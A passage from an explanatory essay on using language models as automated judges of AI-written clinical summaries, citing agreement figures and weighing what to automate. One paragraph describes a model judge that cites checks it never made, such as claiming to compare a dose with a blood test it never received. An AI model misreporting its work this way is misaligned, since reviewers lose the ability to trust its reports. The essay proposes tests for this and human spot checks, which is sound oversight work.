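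GPT-4 is an old model, and it had not seen any of the specialists' critiques. Newer studies often report closer agreement, but the results vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies, ranging from 66% to 96%. How agreement is counted can matter as much as the model. In one of those studies, a model's verdicts matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time.

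In *DeepSurvey* (2026), which concerns AI-written research surveys, the average kappa between a model and human experts was 0.65, close to the 0.70 among the experts. Agreement was weaker in *NPCBench* (2026), where physicians and four models judged answers about caring for patients with a cancer of the upper throat. Agreement ranged from 70.5% to 77.8%, and kappa from 0.39 to 0.55.

An average can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.34 (whether the reply embellished) to 0.97 (whether it failed to refer the user to help). A hospital could use a model for the criteria where it does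 well and leave the others to people. The majority verdict did no better than the best single model (kappa 0.75), so adding models doesn't always help.

### Deciding what to automate

The case for automation is strongest where experts are scarce. The pharmacist can grade a few hundred summaries once, and a model can then apply her critiques to thousands, at any hour and without fatigue. Despite their results, Szymanski and colleagues suggest using models to eliminate the worst AI systems early so that specialists can spend their time on the best ones.

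However, a model that has read the pharmacist's critiques can imitate her reasons without making the checks behind them. It might write that it had compared the dose with the latest blood test when it had never received the test. Any reviewer built from written records carries this risk. A model trained on the records of the most successful judges in an earlier experiment gained nothing from them. Developers can test for the problem by changing only the blood test result in a case. If the model's verdict and reasons stay the same, it isn't using the evidence it cites.

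The automated reviewer may also make the same errors as the tool it reviews. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 summaries. If the reviewer caught 80% of planted errors in a test, the hospital would expect it to miss ten of the 50. But suppose 30 of them come from the admission note, and the reviewer also relies on that note and catches only three. It will miss the other 27, plus four of the remaining 20 errors at the tested rate, for a total of 31. The models in Szymanski's study all came from OpenAI, so shared weaknesses could have contributed to GPT-4's oversights, but the study did not measure this. Using a model from another company may help a little, but giving the reviewer records that the tool did not use should help more, because two different models can still copy the same outdated figure.

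Automation could also leave fewer people practising review, and so weaken the skill that the automated reviewer was built on. Husain repeats the expert's review whenever the product's model changes, and doubts that people can ever leave the process completely. Someone has to recognise the new faults and write critiques of them.

The pharmacist should therefore keep reviewing some summaries herself, including ones the model approved. If she saw only the model's rejections in the kappa example, she would look at five of every 100 outputs and miss the seven bad ones it approved. If she checked 40 randomly chosen approvals a week, she would find about three bad ones on average. She should give her own verdict before she sees the model's.
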